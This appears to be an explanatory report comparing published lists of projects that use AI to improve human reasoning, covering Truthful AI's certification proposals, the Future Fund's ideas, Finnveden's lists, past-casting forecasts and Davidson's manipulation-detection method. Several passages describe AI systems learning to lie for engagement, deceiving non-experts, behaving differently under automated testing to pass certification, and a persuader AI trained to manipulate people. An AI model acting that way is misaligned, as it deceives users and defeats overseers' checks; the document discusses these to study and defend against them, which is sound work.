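# Published project lists for AI tools that improve reasoning before transformative AI: what they propose, share and omit

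## What the lists are and how they can be compared

Since 2021, longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the long-run future) and AI-safety researchers have published about a dozen lists of projects that would use AI to help people find out what is true. Many of the projects are forecasting bots, AI systems that give probabilities for future events without a human forecaster. Others are fact-checkers, or argument tools that break a text or dispute into claims, assumptions and inferences, or find where two people disagree. Some authors also propose truthfulness evaluations, which test how often an AI system says false, misleading, flattering or inconsistent things, and a few propose new laws or institutions.

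The authors mostly write with *transformative AI* in mind: AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most economically relevant work. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote two of the lists, says in the introduction to his first series, Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), that the projects would be especially valuable if such AI arrives within ten years or so. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how the world might prepare for very capable AI.)

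In these texts, *epistemics* means how people and institutions form beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* defines *AI for epistemics* as both getting AI systems to give more truth-conducive answers and building tools that help their users reason. A project can do one without the other. A company could train a highly accurate chatbot without improving its users' own reasoning, while a tool that maps the structure of an argument might help a careful reader even if the model behind it makes mistakes.

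### Why people who expect transformative AI write such lists

Part of the case for these tools is that people may have to make important decisions about AI quickly. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, published a call for grant applications titled *Request for Proposals*, written mainly by Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto. They expect many high-stakes decisions about deploying AI, plausibly under heavy time pressure, and think decision-makers are likely to make significant mistakes, some of which could be catastrophic. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, made a similar point in a speech reproduced in *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, a write-up by the charitable funding platform Manifund. He worries that people and organisations will go wrong for the mundane reason that they had too little time to think.

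Stuhlmüller also expects that people will consult AI whatever anyone does, because decisions made without it will stop being competitive. Finnveden goes further in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), predicting that AI will eventually automate the production and communication of knowledge, including both good and bad persuasion. If that is right, what a minister or chief executive believes will depend heavily on how truthful and competent the available AI systems are.

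Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI systems seizing power comes from "unforced errors". Because hardly anyone powerful wants an AI takeover, the most likely cause of one would be that somebody underestimated the danger. He says his estimate of the probability of takeover would fall by more than half if he knew that people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes the same argument about human extinction.

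This is one researcher's subjective estimate, and it assumes that false beliefs cause most of the harm. A chief executive who judges the risk correctly might still proceed because she expects a rival to. Better shared information could help the two of them agree to slow down, but that takes more than accurate beliefs. Finnveden acknowledges that political and self-serving incentives distort beliefs today and won't go away automatically. So even if an accurate tool existed, the people whose mistakes matter most might not use it.

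In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden argues against leaving all this to future AI systems, even though they will presumably be better at it. One reason is that nobody knows whether AI will become good at analysing a danger before or after it becomes capable of causing it. He also thinks that early choices may be hard to reverse. An institution needs years to earn a reputation for reliability, and people may be willing to endorse an AI-based method only while they don't yet know which side it will support in the controversies they care about.

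Tereick and Prieto add a commercial reason. They expect AI companies to fix blatant errors, such as invented court cases, because customers object to them, but do not expect the same effort on subtler biases that do not affect sales.

*AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that as AI takes over more research and software development, anyone with a large budget for computing power may be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly. Justified trust would then be scarce, as would ways to tell whether a tool is accurate when nobody can easily check its answers. This seems to weaken the case for polishing a particular tool today, though Forethought still favours shaping early versions because users may stay with the tools they first come to rely on.

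### Terms that recur in the lists

*Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Finnveden applies the idea within AI itself. He would like AI's ability to understand and predict the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) to improve relative to its ability to build new technologies (coding, AI research, biological research, robotics). He gives some reasons to think the first can be advanced without the second, though this is not obvious. Work on new technology usually gets clearer feedback from experiments and is easier to model precisely with mathematics. Understanding the world depends more on messy evidence from many disciplines, and political bias interferes with it more often. He acknowledges that all of these differences have exceptions, and he is not confident that favouring understanding is good.

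One worry is that work on reasoning tools speeds up AI in general, for example by producing useful training data. Tereick and Prieto considered this risk for their own grants and judged the net effect more likely to be positive, because the sums were modest and the grants focused on applications rather than the underlying models.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people judge AI answers they could not check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, who only has to follow the points they contest. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. They can test such methods by "sandwiching", in which non-experts use AI help to answer questions that experts can answer, and researchers compare the two sets of answers. These techniques were developed for supervising AI, but they appear in lists about epistemics because a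 layperson deciding whether to believe an AI adviser faces much the same difficulty. Finnveden suggests trying them on controversial questions as well as technical ones, since they may work differently on each.

*Judgmental forecasting* is forecasting that needs judgment because there is too little structured data for a statistical model. Examples include estimating the chance of nuclear war or the effects of an untested technology, where forecasters don't have the decades of measurements that a weather service has.

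The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the *Brier score*: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Exaggeration does not pay. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the score she should expect is

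$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ reflects how uncertain the event is, and no amount of honesty removes it. For this reason a score of 0.15 on one set of questions and 0.20 on another do not show which forecaster is better.

*Community Notes* is the system on X, formerly Twitter, through which users write short notes that add context to posts. Majority approval is not enough for a note to appear: raters who usually disagree must both find it helpful. X's published algorithm gets at this by fitting a formula to everybody's ratings. In simplified form, the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$ is

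$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is a baseline, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is in general, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, with no need for anyone to declare a political side. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's appeal once viewpoint has explained as much as it can, and X shows the note if this number is high enough.

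Suppose that raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Ninety raters in one camp all approve of a note, and ten in the other all reject it. Raw approval is 90%. But a slant of 0.5, with baseline and appeal together at 0.5, reproduces every rating exactly ($0.5+0.5=1$ and $0.5-0.5=0$), so the formula credits the note with only 0.5. Another note wins over 80% of each camp. Slant explains nothing there, and the note gets the full 0.8, ahead of the one with more raw support. (The example leaves out differences in generosity and some statistical corrections.)

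### Which texts count as lists

This report compares the twelve texts or sets of texts that meet three criteria: they are public, they were written by longtermist or AI-safety researchers or funders, and they name several specific projects that use AI for reasoning or shape AI's effect on reasoning.

The two oldest lists are *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, and the project ideas published in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Several essays followed in 2024, including Finnveden's two and *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* by Ozzie Gooen, who heads a small research institute on forecasting and estimation. Benjamin Todd's *Project idea*, from the same year, recommended building organisations that get better at their work as AI improves. It is a borderline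 case because its title refers to a single idea, but the version on the site of his careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, titled *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, distinguishes several things to found, including an AI-enabled consultancy and a policy nonprofit.

Other lists are for people about to build something. Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber prepared *Hackathon categories* for the event where Stuhlmüller spoke. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered a stipend for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects. Chris Leong's *potentially useful projects* concern "wise AI", meaning AI that helps people act wisely. Forethought has also published *AI Tools for Existential Security* and a set of design sketches for particular tools.

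| List | Author or body | Date | Intended reader | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truthful AI* | Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 2021 | AI researchers and policymakers | Long paper |
| Future Fund project ideas | FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Founders and grant applicants | Funding call |
| *Project ideas: Epistemics* | Finnveden, for Forethought | 3 January 2024, revised 20 May 2025 | People looking for a project to take on | Essay |
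| *Project idea: AI for epistemics* | Todd | 20 May 2024 | Would-be founders | Essay |
| *My Current Claims and Cruxes* | Gooen | 26 June 2024 | Researchers interested in AI forecasting | Essay |
| *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* | Finnveden, for Forethought | 23 August 2024 | Researchers choosing what to work on | Essay |
| *Hackathon categories* | Cotton-Barratt, Douglas and Goldhaber | By March 2025 | Hackathon participants | Hackathon brief |
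| *AI Tools for Existential Security* | Forethought | 2025 | Builders and funders | Essay |
| *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* | Future of Life Foundation | 2025 | Researchers and builders | Fellowship call |
| *potentially useful projects* in wise AI | Leong | — | People who want to start a project | Essay |
| Design sketches | Forethought | 2026 | Builders and funders | Set of short essays |
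| *Request for Proposals* | Coefficient Giving | Closed 7 February 2026 | Grant applicants | Funding call |

A dash marks a date that is not established. The hackathon brief has no date either, but *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* (Austin, 2025) described the event as recent on 14 March 2025, so the brief can't be later than that. Finnveden's January list has been revised, so it is risky to use the table to argue that one author had an idea before another.

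The inclusion rule leaves out newsrooms, professional fact-checkers and commercial developers, who have their own plans for such tools. The remaining community is small. Austin Chen, who organised the hackathon, told the roughly forty people there that perhaps everyone who cared about the field was in the room, apart from a few who had joined remotely.

### Counting ideas, and what the count can show

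An idea counts for a list only if the author proposes it as something to do, rather than just mentioning the problem. For instance, Tereick and Prieto discuss AI systems that make up academic papers, but they expect companies to deal with this unprompted, so it doesn't count as a proposal. Their call for tests of whether models agree with or flatter their users does count. How finely one divides the ideas also affects the result. "AI for forecasting" appears on almost every list, but a tool that writes forecasting questions is a narrower proposal, and treating the two as one idea would overstate how much the lists agree.

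An idea's absence from a list is weak evidence that the author dislikes it. Finnveden says that his lists are not exhaustive and that leaving something out need not mean he disapproves. Tereick and Prieto describe the sound-reasoning half of their call as a "best guess", and would not be surprised if some of the best projects they fund were missing from it. What a list includes also depends on the kind of text it appears in. The hackathon brief needed projects that a few people could demonstrate after eight hours, which is too short a time to pass a law, so its omission of legislation is little evidence of any view on legislation. A funder names work that it hopes other people will apply to do.

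An idea's presence on a list is somewhat better evidence than its absence, but only of what an author thought worth writing down. Leong warns that a few of his own entries may do more harm than good. Most entries were untested proposals when they were written, and even an idea that appears on eight lists could fail when someone first measures whether it gives users truer beliefs. Before the hackathon started, Stuhlmüller asked participants what evidence would show that a tool improves people's thinking rather than just being fun to play with.

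## The early lists: Truthful AI (2021) and the Future Fund's project ideas (2022)

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose rules for what AI systems may say. At the time, GPT-3 was among the strongest language models, and it would tell users that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues worried less about such mistakes than about what more capable systems would say once companies trained them to make sales or attract clicks.

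Suppose a company rewards a system for writing headlines that get clicks. The system tries different wordings, and training reinforces the ones that do well. If false headlines do better, the system learns to write them, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Evans and colleagues call a false statement a lie when the system has strategically selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. A conversational system could also tell experts the truth while lying to people who know least about a topic, so that those best able to expose the lie never see it.

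Companies have some commercial reason to sell truthful systems, but *Truthful AI* predicts that the market will supply too little truthfulness. Customers cannot pay to avoid falsehoods they don't notice, and a trustworthy system also benefits people other than its buyer.

### Truthful systems and honest systems

In the paper's terms, a *truthful* system says only what is true, while an *honest* system says only what it believes. For any statement $S$:

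$$\text{truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

An honest system will state a falsehood if it believes it. A system that never says anything is both truthful and honest, so developers also have to reward useful answers. Since no useful system could avoid every error, *Truthful AI* also calls a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

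Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness to one of honesty, though honesty might seem fairer because we don't usually call people liars for sincere mistakes. Outsiders can check a statement against the world without first working out what an AI system believes, or whether it has beliefs at all. A developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system too opaque for any honesty test. An honesty standard could also lead to what they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system for saying something false but penalises it for contradicting its beliefs, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

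"Truthful AI" still proposes testing for honesty where possible. A system could be accurate almost all the time, earn people's trust, and then lie once when the stakes are high. That lie would barely change its average accuracy, but a mismatch between its beliefs and its statements might reveal the lie.

This notion of truthfulness is deliberately narrow, and a truthful system could still mislead someone by choosing which true facts to mention. Truthful AI proposes questioning the system further. A user might ask whether she would think differently after spending a day researching the subject herself. The system would then have to admit the omission, lie or refuse to answer. The standard permits a refusal, but the paper expresses the hope that users would find it suspicious. This hope matters a good deal because a sales system that could no longer get away with falsehoods would probably turn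 to selective truths.

### How the standard would judge a statement

Evaluators don't always know what is true, and an AI system can be wrong through no fault of its developer. *Truthful AI* therefore proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The threshold could differ between legal advice and television recommendations, and it would rise as AI improves.

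*Truthful AI* gives the example of an AI system that sells hats. It says that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only UVB. This is a serious error, because most of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground is UVA. Evaluators would first work out what a customer would take the statement to mean, then judge how likely it is to be true. The hat claim clearly fails this test, which uses all the evidence the evaluators have, including anything that came to light after the sale.

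To decide whether the claim was negligent, evaluators could put the same question to other AI systems that sell things. The claim was negligent if almost all of them gave a much more accurate answer or said they didn't know. The hat-selling system's own ability makes no difference, because otherwise companies could escape penalties by deploying weak systems.

This comparison does not work if every sales system has the same incentive to exaggerate. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators instead give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and train a group of benchmark AI systems to approximate those scores. A statement is negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark both score it below a set threshold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators score the hat claim at 0.1. The claim is negligent if the benchmark systems score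 it at 0.2, but if they score it at 0.6 because the product information available at the time suggested full protection, it is false but not negligent. A manufacturer that withheld contrary test results from its sales system would plausibly still be responsible, as if the system had been given them.

*Truthful AI* treats controversial questions differently. It would let evaluators penalise the flat claim that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, because reasonable people disagree about it. An AI system could still say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people read the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it acknowledged that almost every scientist disagrees.

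On disputed questions, the standard in *Truthful AI* mostly penalises overconfidence, but someone still has to decide which questions are disputed. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a public health agency that wants its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 is airborne. A cautious evaluator might have made the agency hedge a correct and urgent warning. Hedging could also spread to everything AI systems say, much as companies attach long terms of service that few people read. *Truthful AI* predicts that developers will avoid this because constant caveats would irritate users, which seems plausible but is a guess.

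Some falsehoods do good, for instance by protecting a whistleblower's identity. An AI system could often decline to answer instead, as long as it refused consistently enough that the refusal revealed nothing. *Truthful AI* leaves open the possibility of exceptions for undercover police work, perhaps with a court order.

### Certifiers and adjudicators

A *certifier* would test an AI system before a company deploys it, and an *adjudicator* would rule on statements that people challenge afterwards. Either could be a new organisation, an existing standards body or a department of a large technology platform. Certification might be a voluntary quality label, a condition of entry to an app store, or a legal requirement for an industry or country.

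Testing in advance is hard when falsehoods are rare. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, the certifier needs thousands of test inputs to estimate the rate, so it would have to automate much of the testing. But a system that behaved differently with automated testers than with people could pass and then lie to its users. The certifier also has to know that the company deployed the same system it submitted. Evans and colleagues suggest checking this with occasional audits, with loss of certification for companies that cheat.

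Certifiers also need to keep many small inaccuracies from outweighing one serious lie. *Truthful AI* suggests a penalty of $(1-s)^a$, where $s$ is the accuracy score and $a$ sets how heavily severe falsehoods count. With $a=1$, two half-truths scoring 0.5 each are as bad as one complete falsehood scoring 0. With $a=3$, it takes eight half-truths, because $0.5^3 = 1/8$.

Adjudicators would work from real conversations, which avoids the artificiality of testing, but they would need records of what the system said and in what context. They would also miss many lies if they relied on complaints, since someone who has fallen for a lie has no reason to complain. Truthful AI suggests searching a system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, with users' consent. It also suggests having independent organisations try to catch deployed systems saying false things, as consumer groups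 test products. Finnveden, one of the paper's authors, proposed independent truthfulness evaluators again in his 2024 lists.

All of this assumes that the evaluators understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021 a group of human experts could still beat AI on almost any question, but Evans and colleagues expected that to change. Evaluators who can't check a claim must either penalise it, which deprives users of accurate information the system could provide, or accept it, which lets the system make false claims without penalty. Evans and colleagues mainly hoped that evaluators could use trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones, with methods such as debate, but they did not know whether these methods would work in time.

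*Truthful AI* recommends starting with small trials in narrow domains to learn whether certification and adjudication are feasible and whether users want them. It reports no such trials and predicts that practical experience will overturn some of its ideas.

### Capture and censorship

Evans and colleagues admit that a central body with power over what counts as true speech resembles the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might, for example, appoint sympathetic evaluators in a politically sensitive field. Later evaluators might treat their decisions as precedent, or rely on AI systems the original evaluators had approved, so the bias would outlast the people who introduced it. Controls on AI could also spread to human speech if people came to expect each other's AI assistants to vouch for everything they said.

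The main safeguard in *Truthful AI* is to let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, including one that the official evaluators would probably call false. *Truthful AI* treats it as a warning sign if systems are forbidden to express an opinion even when they hedge it carefully. It also recommends that evaluators reopen old rulings when new evidence appears. Having several competing evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but would also raise the chance that somebody captures at least one of them. Decentralised evaluation, on the model of Wikipedia or prediction markets, might be harder to capture. *Truthful AI* argues that some rules about AI falsehoods will probably emerge anyway, and that early work makes good rules more likely.

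These safeguards deal better with honest error than with deliberate capture. A government determined to control AI speech could abolish the protection for hedged opinions, and it would take over an existing system for recording and judging what AI systems say. "Truthful AI" also proposes focusing penalties on egregious falsehoods, which would limit what a captured body could punish. But it acknowledges that some of the hoped-for benefits, such as countering propaganda, may require AI systems to address controversial subjects.

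### The Future Fund's longlist and competition

When it launched, the Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The fund published a longlist of projects it wanted people to start, including several on forecasting.

The Future Fund wanted new prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The platforms would need regulatory approval and wide use, and would ideally include questions about the future of AI. Another entry proposed paying superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) to extend a hundred of the most important charts from Our World in Data, a website that tracks long-run global trends. They would give probability distributions for one,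 three, ten, thirty and a hundred years ahead. Nobody could score the longest forecasts in time to learn much from them, but the fund also said it wanted methods to make forecasts beyond ten years more feasible.

The fund also asked for forecasts that would affect important decisions. It thought a key challenge for forecasting organisations was to ask questions that influential people, such as government officials and large funders, cared about. Finally, it was interested in a "superforecasting institute" where excellent forecasters could make a career of the work. These entries mention AI only as something to forecast, not as a tool for making forecasts.

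The Future Fund (2022) ran a competition to extend the longlist, with a one-week deadline and $5,000 for each idea it accepted. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, announced six winners from close to 1,000 submissions (Beckstead, 2022, *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*).

| Winning idea | Part played by AI |
|---|---|
| Support for independent researchers, perhaps through a virtual institute | None |
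| Translation of effective altruist writing | None |
| More flexible regulation of medical countermeasures during biological catastrophes | None |
| Datasets for AI alignment research | Researchers use the data to train and study AI |
| A company that collects high-quality human data | AI developers use the data for alignment work |
| Detailed, realistic stories about the future | Part of the subject matter |

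Three of the six ideas involve AI, but none would use it to help people reason. The closest is Elizabeth Barnes's proposal for a human-data company. She wanted people to judge whether a critique of an argument was good, or to break a difficult question into easier ones. AI developers need this sort of data for scalable oversight, and Evans and colleagues similarly wanted careful human judgements of truth to train systems on. But Barnes wanted to make alignment research easier, and she did not propose a product for the public.

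The fifteen honourable mentions, which earned $1,000 each, include several projects to improve reasoning without AI, such as a set of free, expert-written encyclopaedias for every academic subject and a betting exchange where two people who disagree could bet against each other and build a public track record. Two of the fifteen are directly about AI, but they concern controlled access to powerful models and the interests of digital minds.

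Beckstead wrote that the fund already knew most of the ideas it liked, and that none seemed exceptional enough to earn more than the standard prize. The winners probably reflect the fund's own judgement more than what the wider community wanted. One reader calculated that none of the publicly posted winners was among the 75 entries with the most votes. The fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022.

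The fund's forecasting ideas depend on human forecasters, and the money would go towards paying them, giving them places to trade and finding them better questions. *Truthful AI* is about rules that people would set for statements made by machines. Cotton-Barratt, a joint first author of the paper, also gave the Future Fund feedback on its competition. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues combine the two approaches, suggesting that evaluators could consult a subsidised prediction market and treat a change in its probabilities as a signal to revisit an old ruling.

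## Lukas Finnveden's two lists of 2024

In the list that Forethought published in January 2024, Finnveden wants AI to make forecasts, whereas the Future Fund's entries had people forecasting AI. He credits many of the ideas in the list to Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI and its effects on society. On his forum profile, Finnveden describes himself as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and states that his opinions are his own.

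Finnveden sorts his projects into three groups: developing the technology, getting people to use it and trust it appropriately, and passing laws against bad persuasion. He admits that the groups overlap.

### Developing the technology

Finnveden names three subjects on which he wants good AI advice early. The first is forecasting, especially conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a war if a government signs a particular treaty. The second is philosophy, including which digital minds deserve moral consideration and when people should stop deliberating and settle on a view. The third is spotting dishonest tactics in a conversation, which another AI might be using.

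Finnveden suggests several tools for everyday reasoning. An AI could learn to pass "ideological Turing tests" by arguing for a view so well that people who hold it mistake the AI for someone who shares it. A user could then ask it how a socialist or a libertarian would respond to her argument. Other tools would fact-check whatever she reads, turn vague claims into measurable ones, or offer a second starting figure when the first might bias her estimate.

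An AI could also search a user's stated views for contradictions, though this might backfire. In a footnote to Forethought's January list, Finnveden notes that someone who firmly believes one conspiracy theory can become more consistent by adopting others that support it. He says researchers should ideally test whether all these tools help people answer difficult questions, but he reports no such tests.

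### Getting AI used and trusted

Outsiders need a way to tell whether an AI system deserves their trust. A developer could train the system to attach a long justification to each answer. If readers could check every step, it would matter less why the system wrote the justification. A company could also describe its training so that outsiders could look for sources of bias, with auditors and whistleblowers as a check on the description's accuracy. A government with its own AI experts could repeat key experiments. Most citizens couldn't, so they would have to rely on track records and on endorsements from people they trust.

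Finnveden proposes surveys to find out what would convince people. Researchers would describe possible futures to officials, AI researchers and ordinary Democrats and Republicans, then ask which AI systems they would trust and why. The answers might reveal an objection nobody had thought of, or show that people trust AI too readily. He warns that people are bad at predicting how they would react to a rough hypothetical.

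One of Finnveden's two favourite projects in the list is an organisation modelled on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its research in enough detail for others to check. The new organisation would use the best available AI in-house to review the evidence on many more topics. If AI allows it to publish fifty times as many reports, outside readers will be unable to check most of them unless they have AI tools they trust to help.

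Finnveden also proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Congress set up the CBO in the 1970s to depend less on the president's budget office. The new agency would likewise make government less dependent on AI companies' advisers and on AI systems shaped by the party in power. Finnveden cites a survey in which over thirty economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the CBO's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, given the legal limits on what it may assume. This is decent evidence that such an agency can make credible budget forecasts, but policy advice also involves disputes over values, which can't be settled by checking later outcomes.

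Alternatively, a government could require all the AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body check that it is. Finnveden would also like AI companies to test their own models for neutrality. A model that writes a poem about Biden should also write one about Trump, and it should answer equally directly whichever side the evidence favors. The group also includes certification of truthful models, an idea from *Truthful AI*, and a book on when people should trust AI.

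### Laws against bad persuasion

Finnveden's other favourite is legislation, though he isn't sure what it should look like. His clearest target is real-time AI content paid for by political campaigns. The law could require a campaign's chatbot to cite a source for every claim and to take the same positions with every voter, so it couldn't promise drivers a lower fuel tax and environmentalists a higher one. Finnveden thinks it would plausibly be good if these rules made it hard to build an engaging campaign bot. A consistency rule would still leave plenty of room for selective emphasis, since the bot could talk to drivers about roads and to environmentalists about forests.

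He also suggests restricting payments by one organisation to change what another's chatbot says. Other rules could require that people be told when they are talking to an AI, as a Californian law already does in some cases. Finnveden proposes testing candidate rules by experiment. Researchers would impose a rule on an AI system, then measure how much worse it became at instilling false beliefs and how much less useful it became for honest purposes.

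### The case for starting early

Reputations take years to earn. A forecasting group that starts today may have a long record of scored predictions by the time a government needs its advice in a crisis, while a better group founded during that crisis would have none. Finnveden adds that the first organisation to fill a niche may keep an advantage for a very long time.

The first-mover advantage would also protect a bad tool that came first. Forethought discusses this risk in *AI for AI for Epistemics* and doubts that building tools earlier makes it worse, since some tool will have that advantage in any case. If the people who worry about misplaced trust hold back, somebody less careful may gain it instead.

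Finnveden also argues that bad beliefs can lock in. He expects people to let AI assistants filter the information they see. Someone might ask their assistant to shield them from arguments for views they find repugnant, though some of those views may be correct, and a community might press its members to do the same. They might then never hear the argument that would have changed their minds. The danger is greatest in subjects like ethics, where there are few objective standards and people who have reasoned badly may be satisfied with their conclusions.

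Finnveden's third argument is that people may endorse a method more readily behind what he calls a veil of ignorance, before they know what answers it will produce. Afterwards, anyone who dislikes the answers has a reason to deny that the method is reliable. In the August essay he adds that people usually expect a good method to support what they already believe, which would make both sides keener on it beforehand.

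This seems right, but people may already have guesses about what future AIs will say, for example if they think today's chatbots are politically biased. People who endorse a method in advance can also drop it later, and Finnveden claims only that going on record might make them more inclined to accept its conclusions.

### Testing forecasts with old text

Scoring a forecast normally takes months or years. Finnveden proposes avoiding the wait by taking an AI model whose training data stop at a known date and asking it about later events whose outcomes researchers already know.

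Suppose a model's training data stop in June 2024. Researchers collect 400 questions that somebody could have asked then and whose answers are now known. On the first 200, they try several methods, such as telling the model to start with how often similar events have happened, and compare the Brier scores. They then run the best method on the other 200 to see whether it helps in general or just happened to suit the first batch.

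A more ambitious version would change how companies train models. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word of a text. If a company sorted its training text by date, the model would practice forecasting as it learned to predict each new month's text. The company could also pause training at intervals, ask the model for explicit probabilities of later events, and score them against what happened. It could save copies along the way, each trained on history up to a different date. Using a copy trained on nothing from the last thirty years, researchers could find out which kinds of reasoning work for thirty-year forecasts. The Future Fund wanted forecasts of this sort, but nobody could score them in time.

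In Forethought's August essay, Finnveden calls this "past-casting" and discusses the practical problems. Researchers could date a web page by finding it in old copies of the web, reading its metadata, or asking an AI to guess. Labeling a 2015 article as 2020 is fairly harmless, because the model just has slightly less old text to learn from, but if a 2020 article is labeled as 2015, the model may learn about the future. Finnveden also didn't know whether training in date order would make models worse. He wanted small trials soon, because a company has to commit to the order before an expensive training run begins.

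Even the simple version has proved hard to do properly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. Knowing that the question is being scored in 2025 is enough to work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, gave away the answer in a similar way.

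Search engines also leak. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of 2021. Some pages simply had the wrong date. Nor are the models' own cutoffs reliable. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing of any meeting between Biden and Xi in 2023 until the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, after which it gave the exact date. (It might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.)

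Small leaks of answers matter because the improvements researchers look for are also small. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) that breaking questions into parts improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. In a test on past events, a method that accidentally found the answers to about 6% of the questions would show the same gain without forecasting any better.

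Training a model only on old text avoids some of these problems. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. It correctly answered 43% of an easy set of science questions, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Another group's 13-billion-parameter model correctly named the person who was American president in 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff. Teaching such a model to hold a conversation can introduce more later information, since the example answers usually come from living people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues therefore allowed only answers built from words in the old documents, plus a short list of common function words.

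Economists have trained similar models with more recent cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) treats its models' results as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) checked for leaks by asking each model who was president. None could name anyone first elected after its cutoff, though subtler leaks could pass that check. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports clear signs that larger modern open models remember economic outcomes, but its tests could not determine whether small date-limited models do.

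For now, researchers seem to have to choose between a strong model and a reasonably clean cutoff. Forecasts over a century would be harder still, because there is too little old text to train a highly capable model. Most of the data would have to be synthetic, and the AI systems writing it would have been trained on recent text.

### Davidson's method for catching manipulation

Finnveden's January list also recommends a method from Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*. Davidson would train one AI to manipulate people so that another can learn how it does it:

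1. Researchers collect true and false statements that most people couldn't judge unaided. A "persuader" AI tries to convince people of each one, and training rewards it whenever it succeeds.
2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms a person can understand.
3. A "detector" AI learns to recognise those techniques, while people check a random sample of its work.
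4. The persuader tries again, but this time the detector helps the people it is talking to. The persuader has to find new techniques, which the detector then learns. The cycle repeats until nothing new turns up.

The persuader stays in a secure environment throughout, and only the detector goes into general use.

Davidson calls a technique "symmetric" if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and "asymmetric" if it works much better for truths. An emotional appeal might be symmetric, while a deductive argument is closer to asymmetric. By counting how often each appears in arguments for true and false claims, the detector could warn a user that an argument has features three times as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one. How worried she should be depends on how many claims are false to begin with:

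$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{features})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{features})}=3\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

If half of the claims she hears are false, the warning raises the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 75%. If only one in ten is false, the warning raises it from 10% to 25%. She would then be wrong three times out of four if she rejected every claim that came with such a warning.

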